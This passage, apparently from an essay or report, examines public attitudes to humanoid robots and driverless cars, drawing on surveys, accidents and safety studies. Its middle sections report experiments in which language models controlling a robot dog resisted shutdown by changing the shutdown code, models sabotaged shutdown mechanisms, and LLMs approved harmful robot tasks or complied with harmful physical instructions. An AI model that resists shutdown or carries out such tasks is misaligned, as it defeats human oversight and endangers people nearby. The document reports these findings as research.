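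Japan has a reputation for being unusually fond of robots, which people often trace to the friendly robots in its comics and films. Hexagon's survey offers some support for this, since only South Koreans were less worried than the Japanese. Two other surveys are evidence against it. *The Age of the Robot* (2025), by QNX, which makes software for robots, asked business decision-makers whether they would trust robots with essential functions in their industry. Japan came last at 63 percent, behind Germany (77 percent), Britain (81 percent) and China (92 percent).

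Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) make the more careful comparison in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*. They showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a box-shaped street-cleaning robot, about a metre long and a metre high, and asked how they would feel about meeting it in public. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Japanese participants reported more fear (2.77, compared with 2.21 in Germany) and saw the robot as more of a physical threat (3.27, compared with 2.52). They were slightly less willing to accept such robots in their city (5.44, compared with 5.74), though that difference was barely significant. The Japanese participants had less experience with robots than the Germans and were no keener on human-like features.

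Japanese participants' average fear of robots was still well below the middle of the scale, and their acceptance was high. Part of the difference between the two countries could also come from how people use rating scales. On nearly every question where the countries clearly differed, the Japanese average was closer to the midpoint, whether the question was about something good, such as trust, or something bad, such as disgust. A general reluctance to choose extreme answers would produce that pattern and make Japanese participants look both more fearful and less accepting.

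Taken together, the surveys give no good reason to think that Japanese people are especially fond of robots. Japan's need for care workers may explain more of its interest in robots than its comics do. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* notes that the country could be short of around 570,000 care workers by 2040. The 4,890 people in that survey, who included older adults, families, care staff and robot developers, were broadly open to care robots at home if the robots respected their privacy and were safe and trustworthy.

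National averages can also hide most of the disagreement. Across the 27 countries in the Eurobarometer, the country someone lived in accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in attitudes. Two Germans will often disagree about robots far more than the average German and the average Greek do. Culture can still matter for a particular design, even within one city. In Dubai, 69 percent of Emirati participants accepted realistic androids, compared with 33 percent of participants from East, South-East and Central Asia, who much preferred cartoonish robots.

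### What meeting a robot changes

Koetsier reports that meeting a humanoid robot appears to change attitudes dramatically. Among the small share of people who had interacted with one, 88 percent described the experience as positive, and the group's interest in buying one was nearly three times that of people who knew humanoids only from films and television. Koetsier concludes that scepticism "flips completely" when people meet a robot, and advises manufacturers to get their machines out of the lab.

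The figures don't show that anyone changed their mind. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 like robots and 800 don't, and a humanoid spends a day at the shopping centre. Half of the people who like robots go to see it, but only one in 40 of the others do. Of its 120 visitors, 100 (83 percent) like robots. A pollster who compared visitors with everyone else would find a very large difference, even if the visit had no effect on anybody. Researchers call this self-selection, and it is a serious problem here because people who already want a humanoid are the most likely to seek one out.

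The two percentages also measure different things. The 78 percent were judging human-like robots as a group, while the 88 percent were judging one encounter. Someone can enjoy shaking hands with a robot at a trade fair and still think that human-like robots will put people out of work.

Visitors' answers after a real encounter have the same weakness. *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head* (Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano, 2026) describes three weeks in which an android head called Kim answered questions at a tourist office, a building authority and the city library in Stuttgart. Kim had a lifelike face that moved, and a version of ChatGPT supplied its replies. It looked at the nearest person, showed emotions, and yawned if nobody spoke to it for a while.

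People who filled in a questionnaire afterwards mostly liked Kim. They rated how useful it would be that day at 7.0 out of 10 in the tourist office, 7.7 in the library and 5.5 at the building authority. When asked for comments, seven people called it something like funny, nice or innovative, and five called it uncanny. More people, ten in all, complained that it took too long to reply. This is a mild reception for an android, the type of robot that should be deepest in the uncanny valley.

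But the researchers collected only 49 questionnaires in 14 days, and nine of the 49 people had come specially to see Kim. Anyone who found the head repulsive could walk past it and would not be counted in the results. Some visitors also discussed their answers with the people around them. Because nobody answered the questions before meeting Kim, the ratings can't show whether the meeting made people more or less favourable.

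Novelty is another problem. Half the people in Stuttgart had spent five minutes or less with Kim. A talking head is entertaining for that long, but the fun might have worn off after repeated visits, especially given Kim's slow replies. Złotowski and colleagues found that discomfort can wear off too. A single short encounter could therefore make the long-run effect of living with robots look better or worse than it will be.

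Statistical methods can only partly make up for the lack of experiments. Zeng and colleagues used software that infers likely causes from patterns in a single survey. The results suggested that experience with robots increases acceptance indirectly, through things like trust. That is plausible, but it depends on the assumption that no unmeasured trait affected both experience and acceptance. A general love of gadgets would affect both, and although the researchers measured people's affinity for technology, a short questionnaire is unlikely to capture all of it.

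A better test would randomly assign people to meet a humanoid or not, and question both groups beforehand and again some months later. To help test the expectation about alignment, it would also need to include questions about AI in general, because a visitor could come away from Kim less afraid of robots and more impressed by what AI can do.

The type of robot probably matters too. Michael Szollosy, a robotics researcher quoted by Hexagon, says that fear often disappears when people meet a robot, "especially a small, friendly one", and that you can almost hear them decide it won't take over the world. They are right about that robot, but alignment researchers worry about far more capable systems, and meeting a small robot provides no evidence about those. If Szollosy's observation is typical, contact with today's robots could make people less concerned about alignment for a bad reason.

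A bad encounter could have the opposite effect, but public demonstrations rarely include one. The companies choose the robot, the floor and the routine, and usually have someone nearby with an emergency stop. People who share a pavement or a workplace with humanoids will see more failures.

### What people say they are worried about

The share of people who worry about jobs depends heavily on whose job the question is about. The highest figure comes from OODA Loop's summary of a survey by the company United Robotics, which polled nearly 8,000 people in the United States, Canada, France, Italy and Germany.

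| Survey | Worry or expectation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United Robotics, in OODA Loop | Robots could take jobs away from people | Nearly 80% |
| Hexagon | Job replacement, as a main worry about robots at work | 41% |
| YouGov | Job displacement, as a concern about household robots | 21% |
| Pittsburgh Robotics Network | AI will displace them from their own job | 12% |

A campaigner could quote the first row accurately to argue that the public is terrified of robots, and a manufacturer could do the same with the last row to argue that it isn't.

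People's main worries about having a robot at home are practical. In YouGov's American poll, people most often chose cost (60 percent), followed by reliability and performance (49 percent), privacy and data security (48 percent), the safety of family members (43 percent) and lack of space (33 percent). Participants in the study by Radka and colleagues also raised space, safety and privacy, without choosing from a list. The title of PC Gamer's article about Cakmak's research, *It has to be 100 percent safe because I cannot escape it*, comes from one person's worry. For someone who depends on a robot to get out of bed, a fault that would annoy other people could be dangerous.

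In Hexagon's survey, adults' top worry about robots at work was that someone would hack or misuse them and put data and systems at risk. This was chosen by 51 percent, compared with 41 percent for malfunction or physical harm and 41 percent for lost jobs. In the Pittsburgh survey, 62 percent of people said they would rather use robots developed in the United States (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Security concerns may partly explain that preference, though national pride or a wish to protect American jobs could also explain it. If the preference is mainly about security, it may soon matter politically, because Chinese companies make nearly all of the world's humanoids.

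None of these worries requires a robot to have goals of its own. Researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) heard similar worries. In LSE's *What we feel about robots*, Dario Krpan says trust came up often, along with privacy and harm.

Loss of control is almost absent from the published results, partly because pollsters rarely ask about it. It was not among the six concerns that YouGov reported. Hexagon states that robots "going rogue" are not the public's top concern, but it gives percentages only for other fears, such as hacking, malfunction and jobs. The closest figure is from the Brookings survey, which, according to News4JAX, found that only 9 percent of Americans were very worried that robots would take over. That survey is eight years old, and "take over" could mean taking control of the government or replacing workers.

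When a survey's list of concerns leaves out loss of control, people who fear it have to choose another option. A man who thinks a household robot might learn the wrong goal and resist being switched off would probably choose malfunction or harm from Hexagon's published options. So would his neighbour, who only thinks the robot might drop a pan on her foot. Hexagon also found that 86 percent of adults consider clear rules about what robots can and can't do essential, but these two people could agree on that and still want entirely different rules.

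Newer questions don't necessarily get any closer to measuring concern about AI alignment. On 4 December 2026, YouGov's *Do you think that companies that make robots should or should not* (2026) asked people in Britain whether companies should be allowed to make robots that look exactly like humans. A person could want to ban such robots for reasons unrelated to the robots' goals, such as finding them creepy, worrying that criminals could use them to impersonate people, or thinking that they blur the line between humans and machines.

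Adding "robots pursuing goals that their makers did not intend" to the poll's list would help, but people who had never thought of the idea might choose it because it sounds alarming, and the poll would then overstate how many were already worried. A pollster could avoid this by asking people to describe in their own words what might go wrong with a robot before showing them the list. Comparing the two answers would indicate how many people already had the worry and how many recognised it only when they saw it.

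## Robot accidents, and which of them are alignment failures

An accident could quickly change how people answer polls about robots, and the size of the change need not match the severity of the injury. In February 2019, a robot arm ruptured the intestines of an American worker who had stepped inside a laser machine to find a fault. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of such cases, has only one source, a file from the workplace-safety regulator. In June 2026, a humanoid robot at a show in China kicked a small boy, who escaped serious injury. Within a week, news sites in South Korea, Poland and the United States had covered the incident.

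The boy's age and the existence of a video explain some of that difference. The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) helps explain the rest. Slovic and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable each seemed, and found that most of the ratings reflected two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic, and unfamiliarity is high for those that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings mostly followed the number of deaths they expected each year.

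Slovic also argued that an accident can act as a signal. A train crash may kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains, because people already know how trains can fail. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but it led to much stricter regulation and more public opposition to nuclear power, because people took it as a warning of worse to come.

How much an accident alarms people depends on what they think it is an example of. An industrial robot arm is more like the train. Factories have used these arms behind fences for decades, so the public learns little from another injury. A humanoid is unfamiliar, so people may take one kick as a sign of what thousands of similar robots could do. Dread is harder to predict. A robot weighing about as much as a ten-year-old can't cause a catastrophe by itself, but someone who sees it as an early example of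 machines that nobody can control may still dread it.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) ask why risks that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern. They argue that journalists, campaigners, officials and friends interpret news of an event as they pass it on, and can make the event seem more or less serious.

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that draws the attention of the public and politicians at about the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents, and found that most such events changed which issues dominated debate in their policy area. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. If a humanoid injured someone, its maker would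 probably point to one careless event organiser, while a trade union would probably talk about safety at work and an AI safety group about loss of control.

### Recent accidents with humanoids

The boy's accident happened on 1 June 2026 at a Children's Day event in Ürümqi, in north-western China, where a Unitree G1 was performing a programmed series of kung-fu moves. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the kindergarten-age boy leaned in close during a spinning kick, and the robot's foot hit him in the abdomen, leaving him crouched in pain. Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object, and cites experts who said that this could injure a young child's internal organs. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) reports that, according to the organisers, the boy did not need hospital treatment.

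Both reports attribute the accident to the robot carrying out its routine while a child was within reach. Lim adds that humanoids like the G1 are still poor at noticing and avoiding sudden changes around them. A barrier a few metres from the robot would have prevented the injury.

Some people online interpreted the kick very differently. Kowal reproduces a post by the commentator Mario Nawfal joking that the world was "one software update away from Terminator". Kowal found no sign of intent in the kick but still wanted the authorities to make manufacturers add safeguards. Neither Kowal nor Lim mentions any action by a regulator, so as far as these reports show, the video drew attention but did not lead to the policy change that a major focusing event can bring.

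A G1 had already hurt a child in March, when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi province, according to Lim. Kowal describes what appears to be the same accident and says the robot hit the child in the face without causing a serious injury. Lim also mentions a robot that left its track at a robot sports competition in China and ran into a spectator, but gives no cause.

*This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video of a Chinese robot that was training for a competition in August when it slammed into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. No injuries were reported. The likely cause is a failure of steering or balance.

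| Accident | Reported harm | Likely cause | Evidence of an unintended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 kicks a boy in Ürümqi | Pain, no serious injury | Programmed show, with a child too close | None |
| G1 hits a child in Shanxi | No serious injury | Programmed show, with a child too close | None |
| Robot leaves its track and hits a spectator | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Robot hits a wall in training | Damage to the robot | Steering or balance fault | None |

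None of the four accidents is known to be an alignment failure. In the third, the robot failed to follow a bend in a track, probably because of a steering fault or operator error, though almost any cause is possible.

Two other widely shared stories are too poorly documented to include. In September 2026, Organiser's *Humanoid robot's attack-like moves spark safety concerns in China* (2026) reported that a humanoid under test had appeared to kick an engineer and knock away his remote control. The headline called the moves "attack-like", but no second report confirms the story or gives a cause. The same month, Qué!'s *Un robot humanoide viral agrede a un humano* (2026) described a humanoid almost two metres tall hitting a person in a cage in San Francisco. The cage suggests a staged fight, in which the robot would be meant to hit its opponent.

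The kick in Ürümqi could be called an alignment failure only in the broad sense that the robot did something the organisers didn't want. Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended", but the organisers didn't intend to hurt a child. In this broad sense, a lawnmower that cuts someone's foot is also an alignment failure. The G1 was replaying a sequence of movements and had no goal that the kick could serve, so better training of an AI system's goals would not have helped.

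A robot dog is an even clearer example of a machine that looked hostile while following its instructions exactly. The AI company Anthropic describes an exercise in which two teams tried to program robot dogs, one with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. The team with Claude told its dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The dog charged toward the other team until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off. Anthropic blames the team's arithmetic, but a person who saw only the charge might have thought the dog had picked a target.

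*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies were about physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer covered cybersecurity or standards. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) points out that when a robot injures someone, the blame could fall on the person who gave the command, the robot's manufacturer or the company that trained its AI model, and that nobody has tested the relevant liability laws in such a case.

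### Language models that control robots

A robot performing a fixed dance routine makes no decisions. But if a robot runs on a language model, the model may have to work out what an instruction means in a particular room and how to carry it out. It could choose badly or pursue something nobody asked for. Researchers have begun testing for these failures before such robots are common.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested whether language models would discriminate against people if they controlled a robot. They gave two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, unfinished sentences written from a robot's point of view. In one, a robot on security patrol rates people as low, medium or high risk. The researchers changed only the description of the person, such as "Muslim" or "blind", and measured how likely the model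 was to choose each ending.

Mistral gave a probability of at least 0.7 that a person described as Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern was a high security risk. It chose disgust as the robot's facial expression for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people. GPT-3.5 rated blind and paralysed people as less trustworthy partners for a shared task. Both models also gave white and able-bodied people low priority for rescue, so the bias did not always go against disadvantaged groups.

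In the other half of the study, Azeem and colleagues wrote 31 harmful tasks and asked four chatbots available in December 2023 whether a robot should accept each one and whether it would be feasible. HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2 model, rated 10 of the tasks acceptable. ChatGPT rated 8 acceptable, Google's Gemini rated 3, and Microsoft's CoPilot rated 1. Euronews (2025) reports that the tasks Meta's model approved included stealing credit card information and reporting people to unnamed authorities because of how they planned to vote.

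The chatbots' answers depended heavily on wording. All four rejected "sexual predation" when the task used those words, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an order to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. The only harmful task that all four accepted was moving a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, out of reach without permission. Errors fell from about a fifth of all tasks, harmless ones included, to about an eighth when the researchers asked the chatbots to judge whether a task was acceptable as well as how difficult it was, though owners are unlikely to ask a robot for that judgment before giving it an order.

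When the study appeared in a journal, King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) announced that robots powered by popular AI models were unsafe for general use. This claim goes further than the evidence. The study used no robots, only chatbots that each filled in a table once for each version of the questions. The chatbots were also nearly two years old by the time of publication. Azeem and colleagues defend a deliberately strict standard, borrowed from aviation, under which a single dangerous failure is enough to call a system unsafe until someone finds and fixes the cause. The four chatbots clearly failed that standard, but the results are little help in estimating how often a current robot would do harm.

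*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) fills much of that gap with newer models and a real robot. It tested seven leading models on harmful instructions, first as text requests and then while each model controlled a two-armed robot. The models refused 73 percent of the text requests, but only 18 to 25 percent of the instructions when they controlled a simulated version of the robot, even when the researchers told them what objects were in front of them.

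The results on the physical robot were similar. Six models that controlled the position of the robot's grippers refused 18 percent of 612 trials, compared with 19 percent in simulation. Three models that set the angle of each joint refused 41 percent of 252 trials, compared with 31 percent in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every harmful request in text but none on the physical robot.

The trial records show that some models missed the hazard, some named it but did not work out what would happen, and some recognised the danger and went ahead. A model that misses a hazard lacks competence, but one that understands the danger and acts anyway is closer to misalignment, because its developers trained it to refuse such requests and the training did not carry over to the robot. These cases are also misuse, since the harmful goal came from the person giving the instruction. Barez reports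 that outsiders can also manipulate some of these robots into dangerous behaviour.

### A robot dog and its off switch

One experiment comes closer to what alignment researchers fear, because nobody asked for the harmful behaviour. By February 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* had described a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog. Palisade, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told the model to patrol a room. The model could see through the dog's camera and send it movement commands. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing it would switch off the dog at its next action.

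When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes took steps to keep the robot dog running, such as changing the shutdown code. It did this in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 60 percent, so the two results don't conflict. In simulation, explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it.

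The experiment grew out of a much larger one without robots. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several of which sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Behaviour differed greatly between models and also depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown.

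Researchers disagree about what this behaviour means. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's software test and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, with no agenda of its own. When the researchers told the model clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, it stopped resisting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that most of the resistance in the larger experiment came from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, and that the results for most of the others could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

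These objections weaken the idea that current models fear being switched off, but they don't remove the older worry that a system will resist shutdown just to finish its task. Google DeepMind's explanation describes a simple version of this. The strongest reason for reassurance is that a clearer instruction stopped the behaviour. In Palisade's simulated robot trials, however, an explicit instruction did not fully stop it, perhaps because the instruction allowed shutdown without saying that shutdown came first. People will often give household robots vague orders, and few will think to say that shutting down takes priority over chores.

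The robot dog is therefore a better example of an alignment failure than any of the public accidents, although Palisade set up the situation to look for such a failure and nobody was in danger.

### What an onlooker can see

Someone who watched the robot dog's test without access to its code would have seen a person press a red button and the dog keep walking, and most people would assume the button was broken. The students who heard Nao beg to stay on had the opposite experience. Its emotional protest was scripted, and it did not try to stop them from turning it off.

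The same problem could arise at home. All four chatbots in the study by Azeem and colleagues approved moving a mobility aid out of its owner's reach. If a robot put a wheelchair in the corner of a bedroom while its owner was in bed, a visitor would probably think it was tidying up. A robot that fell against the bed would be much more frightening to watch, even if it had only slipped on a rug.

A robot that swings its leg or stumbles toward someone looks aggressive, but a misaligned choice may involve no unusual movement. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt and the flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Even after an injury, no one could tell from the movement alone whether the robot had failed to see the hand, had misjudged the distance, or had seen the hand and poured anyway because its plan gave more weight to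 finishing the task.

To tell alignment failures from other accidents, investigators need a record of what the system detected and how it chose its actions. Google DeepMind could explain Gemini's behaviour because it had the model's written reasoning, and *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* relied on similar records. After an accident in a home, the manufacturer might be the only one with those records, and it would have good commercial reasons to call the accident a simple malfunction. That may well be true, but neighbours and journalists could not check it.

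This also limits what the four public accidents can show about how common alignment failures are. They became news because they looked dramatic or involved a child. People would rarely share a video of a robot quietly doing the wrong job, and its owner might return it to the shop as faulty.

If a humanoid accident does become a focusing event, its cause will probably be a fall, a careless operator or a crowd that got too close. The obvious remedies would be barriers, better sensors and clearer liability. Some of these could also protect people from misaligned robots. Barez proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake that works even when the AI fails. A brake that the software cannot override would have stopped Palisade's robot dog regardless of what the model did, but it would not stop a misaligned program that has no body.

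## Driverless cars as a test of visible physical AI

Humanoid robots are too new to show how people react after years of sharing public space with physical AI. Driverless cars are the best available comparison. They use AI to move through public streets, among people who didn't choose to be near them. They have killed people, and pollsters have asked Americans about them for a decade. They can test whether a common or dangerous machine makes people worry about AI in general and then about alignment. Because they don't look human, they can't test whether a human shape leads people to see a mind in a machine.

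Most driverless cars that people encounter today are robotaxis, which passengers book through an app. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo offers rides in 11 cities, according to Gizmodo, and provides nearly half a million paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs.

### Fear before and after the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on a phone.

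The American Automobile Association (AAA) had been asking drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In December 2017, 63 percent said yes. In early April 2018, less than three weeks after the crash, 73 percent did, according to AAA - The Auto Club Group's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). The share rose most among millennials, the generation most enthusiastic about the technology, going from 49 to 64 percent.

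The first survey had 1,004 respondents and the second 1,014, which is enough to check whether chance could explain the ten-point rise. For two simple random samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 1,004 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 1,014) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

Chance would produce a gap of more than about 4 points (1.96 standard errors) only one time in twenty. Real polls are less precise because pollsters weight the answers to match the population. The Detroit Bureau gives a margin of error of 4 points for the April survey. If the December survey had the same margin, the margin for the difference would be √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The rise is larger than both thresholds, so it was almost certainly real, although its true size could be anywhere from about 4 to 16 points.

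The cause of the rise in fear is less certain. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* points to a second death that March, in a Tesla whose driver was using the company's Autopilot assistance system. The surveys can't separate the effects of the two crashes.

The rise also looks less dramatic beside the other results.

| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride | Survey method |
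|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 78% | Old |
| December 2017 | 63% | Old |
| April 2018 | 73% | Old |
| January 2019 | 71% | Old |
| 2022 | 55% | New |
| January 2023 | 68% | New |
| January 2024 | 66% | New |
| January 2025 | 61% | New |

*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that fear of self-driving cars had fallen by 15 percentage points during 2017. The crashes reversed only two-thirds of that fall. In the first survey, 75 percent of U.S. drivers had been afraid (Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016), so Americans were no more afraid after Tempe than they had been two years earlier. The December 2017 result was unusually low.

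The higher level of fear lasted at least nine months. In January 2019 it was 71 percent, well within sampling error of the April figure. AAA's press release *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) said attitudes had "not rebounded" since the crashes, while an AAA fact sheet (2019) called feelings "mostly unchanged" over the whole series. Both are accurate, because the first compares 2019 with December 2017 and the second compares it with 2016.

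Later trends are harder to trace because AAA changed its method in 2021 and warns against comparing results from before and after the change, as Puma notes in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise*. A separate survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found only marginal changes in attitudes between 2018 and 2020 (*Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018–2020*, 2022).

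### The accident that ended Cruise's robotaxis

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began a standard manoeuvre for getting a damaged car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet toward the kerb. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

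California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, including by failing at first to disclose the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days. It recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive left in November. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million federal penalty over incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

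This hurt the company far more than one would have predicted from public opinion. According to Carey, in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future*, 66 percent of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in January 2024, three months after the accident, and 25 percent were unsure. A year earlier, before the accident, the share who were afraid had already risen from 55 to 68 percent. AAA linked that rise to crashes in which drivers had relied too much on assistance systems.

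There is no sign that the accident was followed by a national rise in fear like the one after Tempe, though it may have upset people in San Francisco or slowed a decline in fear. By January 2025 the share who were afraid had fallen to 61 percent (Kothari), and Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that 13 percent would trust a self-driving car, up from 9 percent.

### Riders, and the people who choose to ride

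People who have ridden in robotaxis are much more positive about self-driving vehicles than people who haven't. The research firm J.D. Power (2024) found that 76 percent of robotaxi passengers had confidence in self-driving vehicles, compared with 20 percent of the general public who had not ridden in one. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a similar gap from a national survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Forty percent of those who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of those who hadn't.

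These gaps could come from the ride or from the kind of person who takes one, and the same difficulty arises when people choose to meet a humanoid robot. For selection to explain the whole gap in Bishop's figures, very comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely as others to ride. Out of 1,000 adults, 50 have ridden, 930 haven't, and the rest are unsure or gave no answer. Forty percent of the riders (20 people) and 5 percent of the non-riders (about 47) are very comfortable, which makes 67 in total. If riding changed nobody's mind, 20 of those 67 chose to ride (30 percent), compared with 30 of the 913 less comfortable riders and non-riders (3 percent).

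That difference is large, but others are just as large. For *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in early 2026. They found that people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden in a driverless car as people aged 65 and over, and that adults with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. If age and education can make this much difference, being comfortable with the idea surely could too.

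Some of the effect of riding is probably real. In an earlier study by J.D. Power, 47 percent of riders said they had gained trust during a ride. AAA surveyed passengers on a free driverless shuttle in Las Vegas, and The Enterprise reports that early results showed a 30 percent increase in positive sentiment. Both studies asked about change, which is better than comparing riders with people who have never ridden. But the passengers had volunteered, and people don't always remember their earlier views accurately. As with humanoids, an experiment that assigned rides at random would settle whether the experience itself increases trust.

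Riding in a driverless car does not seem to make people less interested in control. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans wanted to be able to take over a driverless car if something went wrong, and the same share wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. Riders were just as likely as non-riders to want both, even though they were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport.

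### Cities with robotaxis

People can also get used to driverless cars by walking past them. J.D. Power found that 34 percent of non-riders in cities with robotaxis had confidence in the technology, 14 points above the national figure for non-riders. The sample was fairly small, with 733 riders and non-riders across five cities, according to Automotive Dive. In a 2026 survey described by InsideEVs, 30 percent of parents in Waymo's service areas said they would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12 percent of parents elsewhere. Briefly's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* adds that 52 percent of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal.

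Residents did not choose to have the cars around them, so there is less self-selection among them than among riders. But Waymo chose the cities, and its choices may have favoured places where people already liked the idea. San Francisco and Phoenix differ from the rest of the country in income, weather and enthusiasm for technology. Even in Los Angeles, a major Waymo market, most people remain sceptical about safety. Only 5 percent of the 1,280 county residents surveyed in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) had recently used a robotaxi service.

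Some people have attacked driverless cars. In 2018 the New York Times reported 21 attacks on Waymo's test vehicles in Chandler, Arizona, over two years. People slashed tyres and threw rocks, and one man waved a gun. Some residents said they didn't want to be part of an experiment, and one said a car had nearly hit his child. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, mainly to protest against traffic and surveillance. A crowd burned a Waymo car in the city's Chinatown in February 2024, and people protesting against immigration raids burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025.

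People who set fire to robotaxis had many different grievances, and some may only have wanted to burn something expensive, so the attacks are weak evidence of a revolt against AI. They are also a poor measure of general opinion, because a few dozen people can carry out all of them in a city where thousands ride in robotaxis every day.

Nationally, people have not grown more comfortable with driverless cars as the cars have become more familiar. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that as robotaxis spread, drivers became less comfortable with fully automated taxis, buses and private cars, and trusted full automation less to prevent crashes. J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) found that awareness of self-driving vehicles kept growing in 2026 but confidence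 in them did not. Bishop found that 71 percent of Americans would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving vehicle.

People can also become more willing to use a machine while approving of it less. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, even as more of them considered using it. As with robots and jobs, many Americans expect the change to affect other people rather than themselves. About a third think driverless cars will be common within five years, but only 19 percent would own or lease one, according to a Gallup poll in the Miami Herald.

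### What people argued about

If visible physical AI leads people to think about alignment, there should be some evidence of it after eight years of deaths, burned vehicles and hearings involving driverless cars, but the record is mostly about roads, work and who gets to decide.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing after the Tempe crash, and a federal bill to speed up driverless cars stalled in the Senate amid disputes over safety and the right to sue. Senators held a hearing the day after investigators published their findings in November 2019. One main question was whether companies should have to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill requiring human safety operators in heavy driverless trucks. The Teamsters union backed it to protect jobs, but the governor vetoed it. A 2024 California law lets police issue notices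 to companies whose driverless cars break traffic rules. Another bill that year would have given cities more power over robotaxis, but it failed. In February 2026, senators questioned Waymo and Tesla executives about school buses, Chinese-made vehicles and Waymo's remote staff in the Philippines. None of these bills addressed the goals of AI systems in general.

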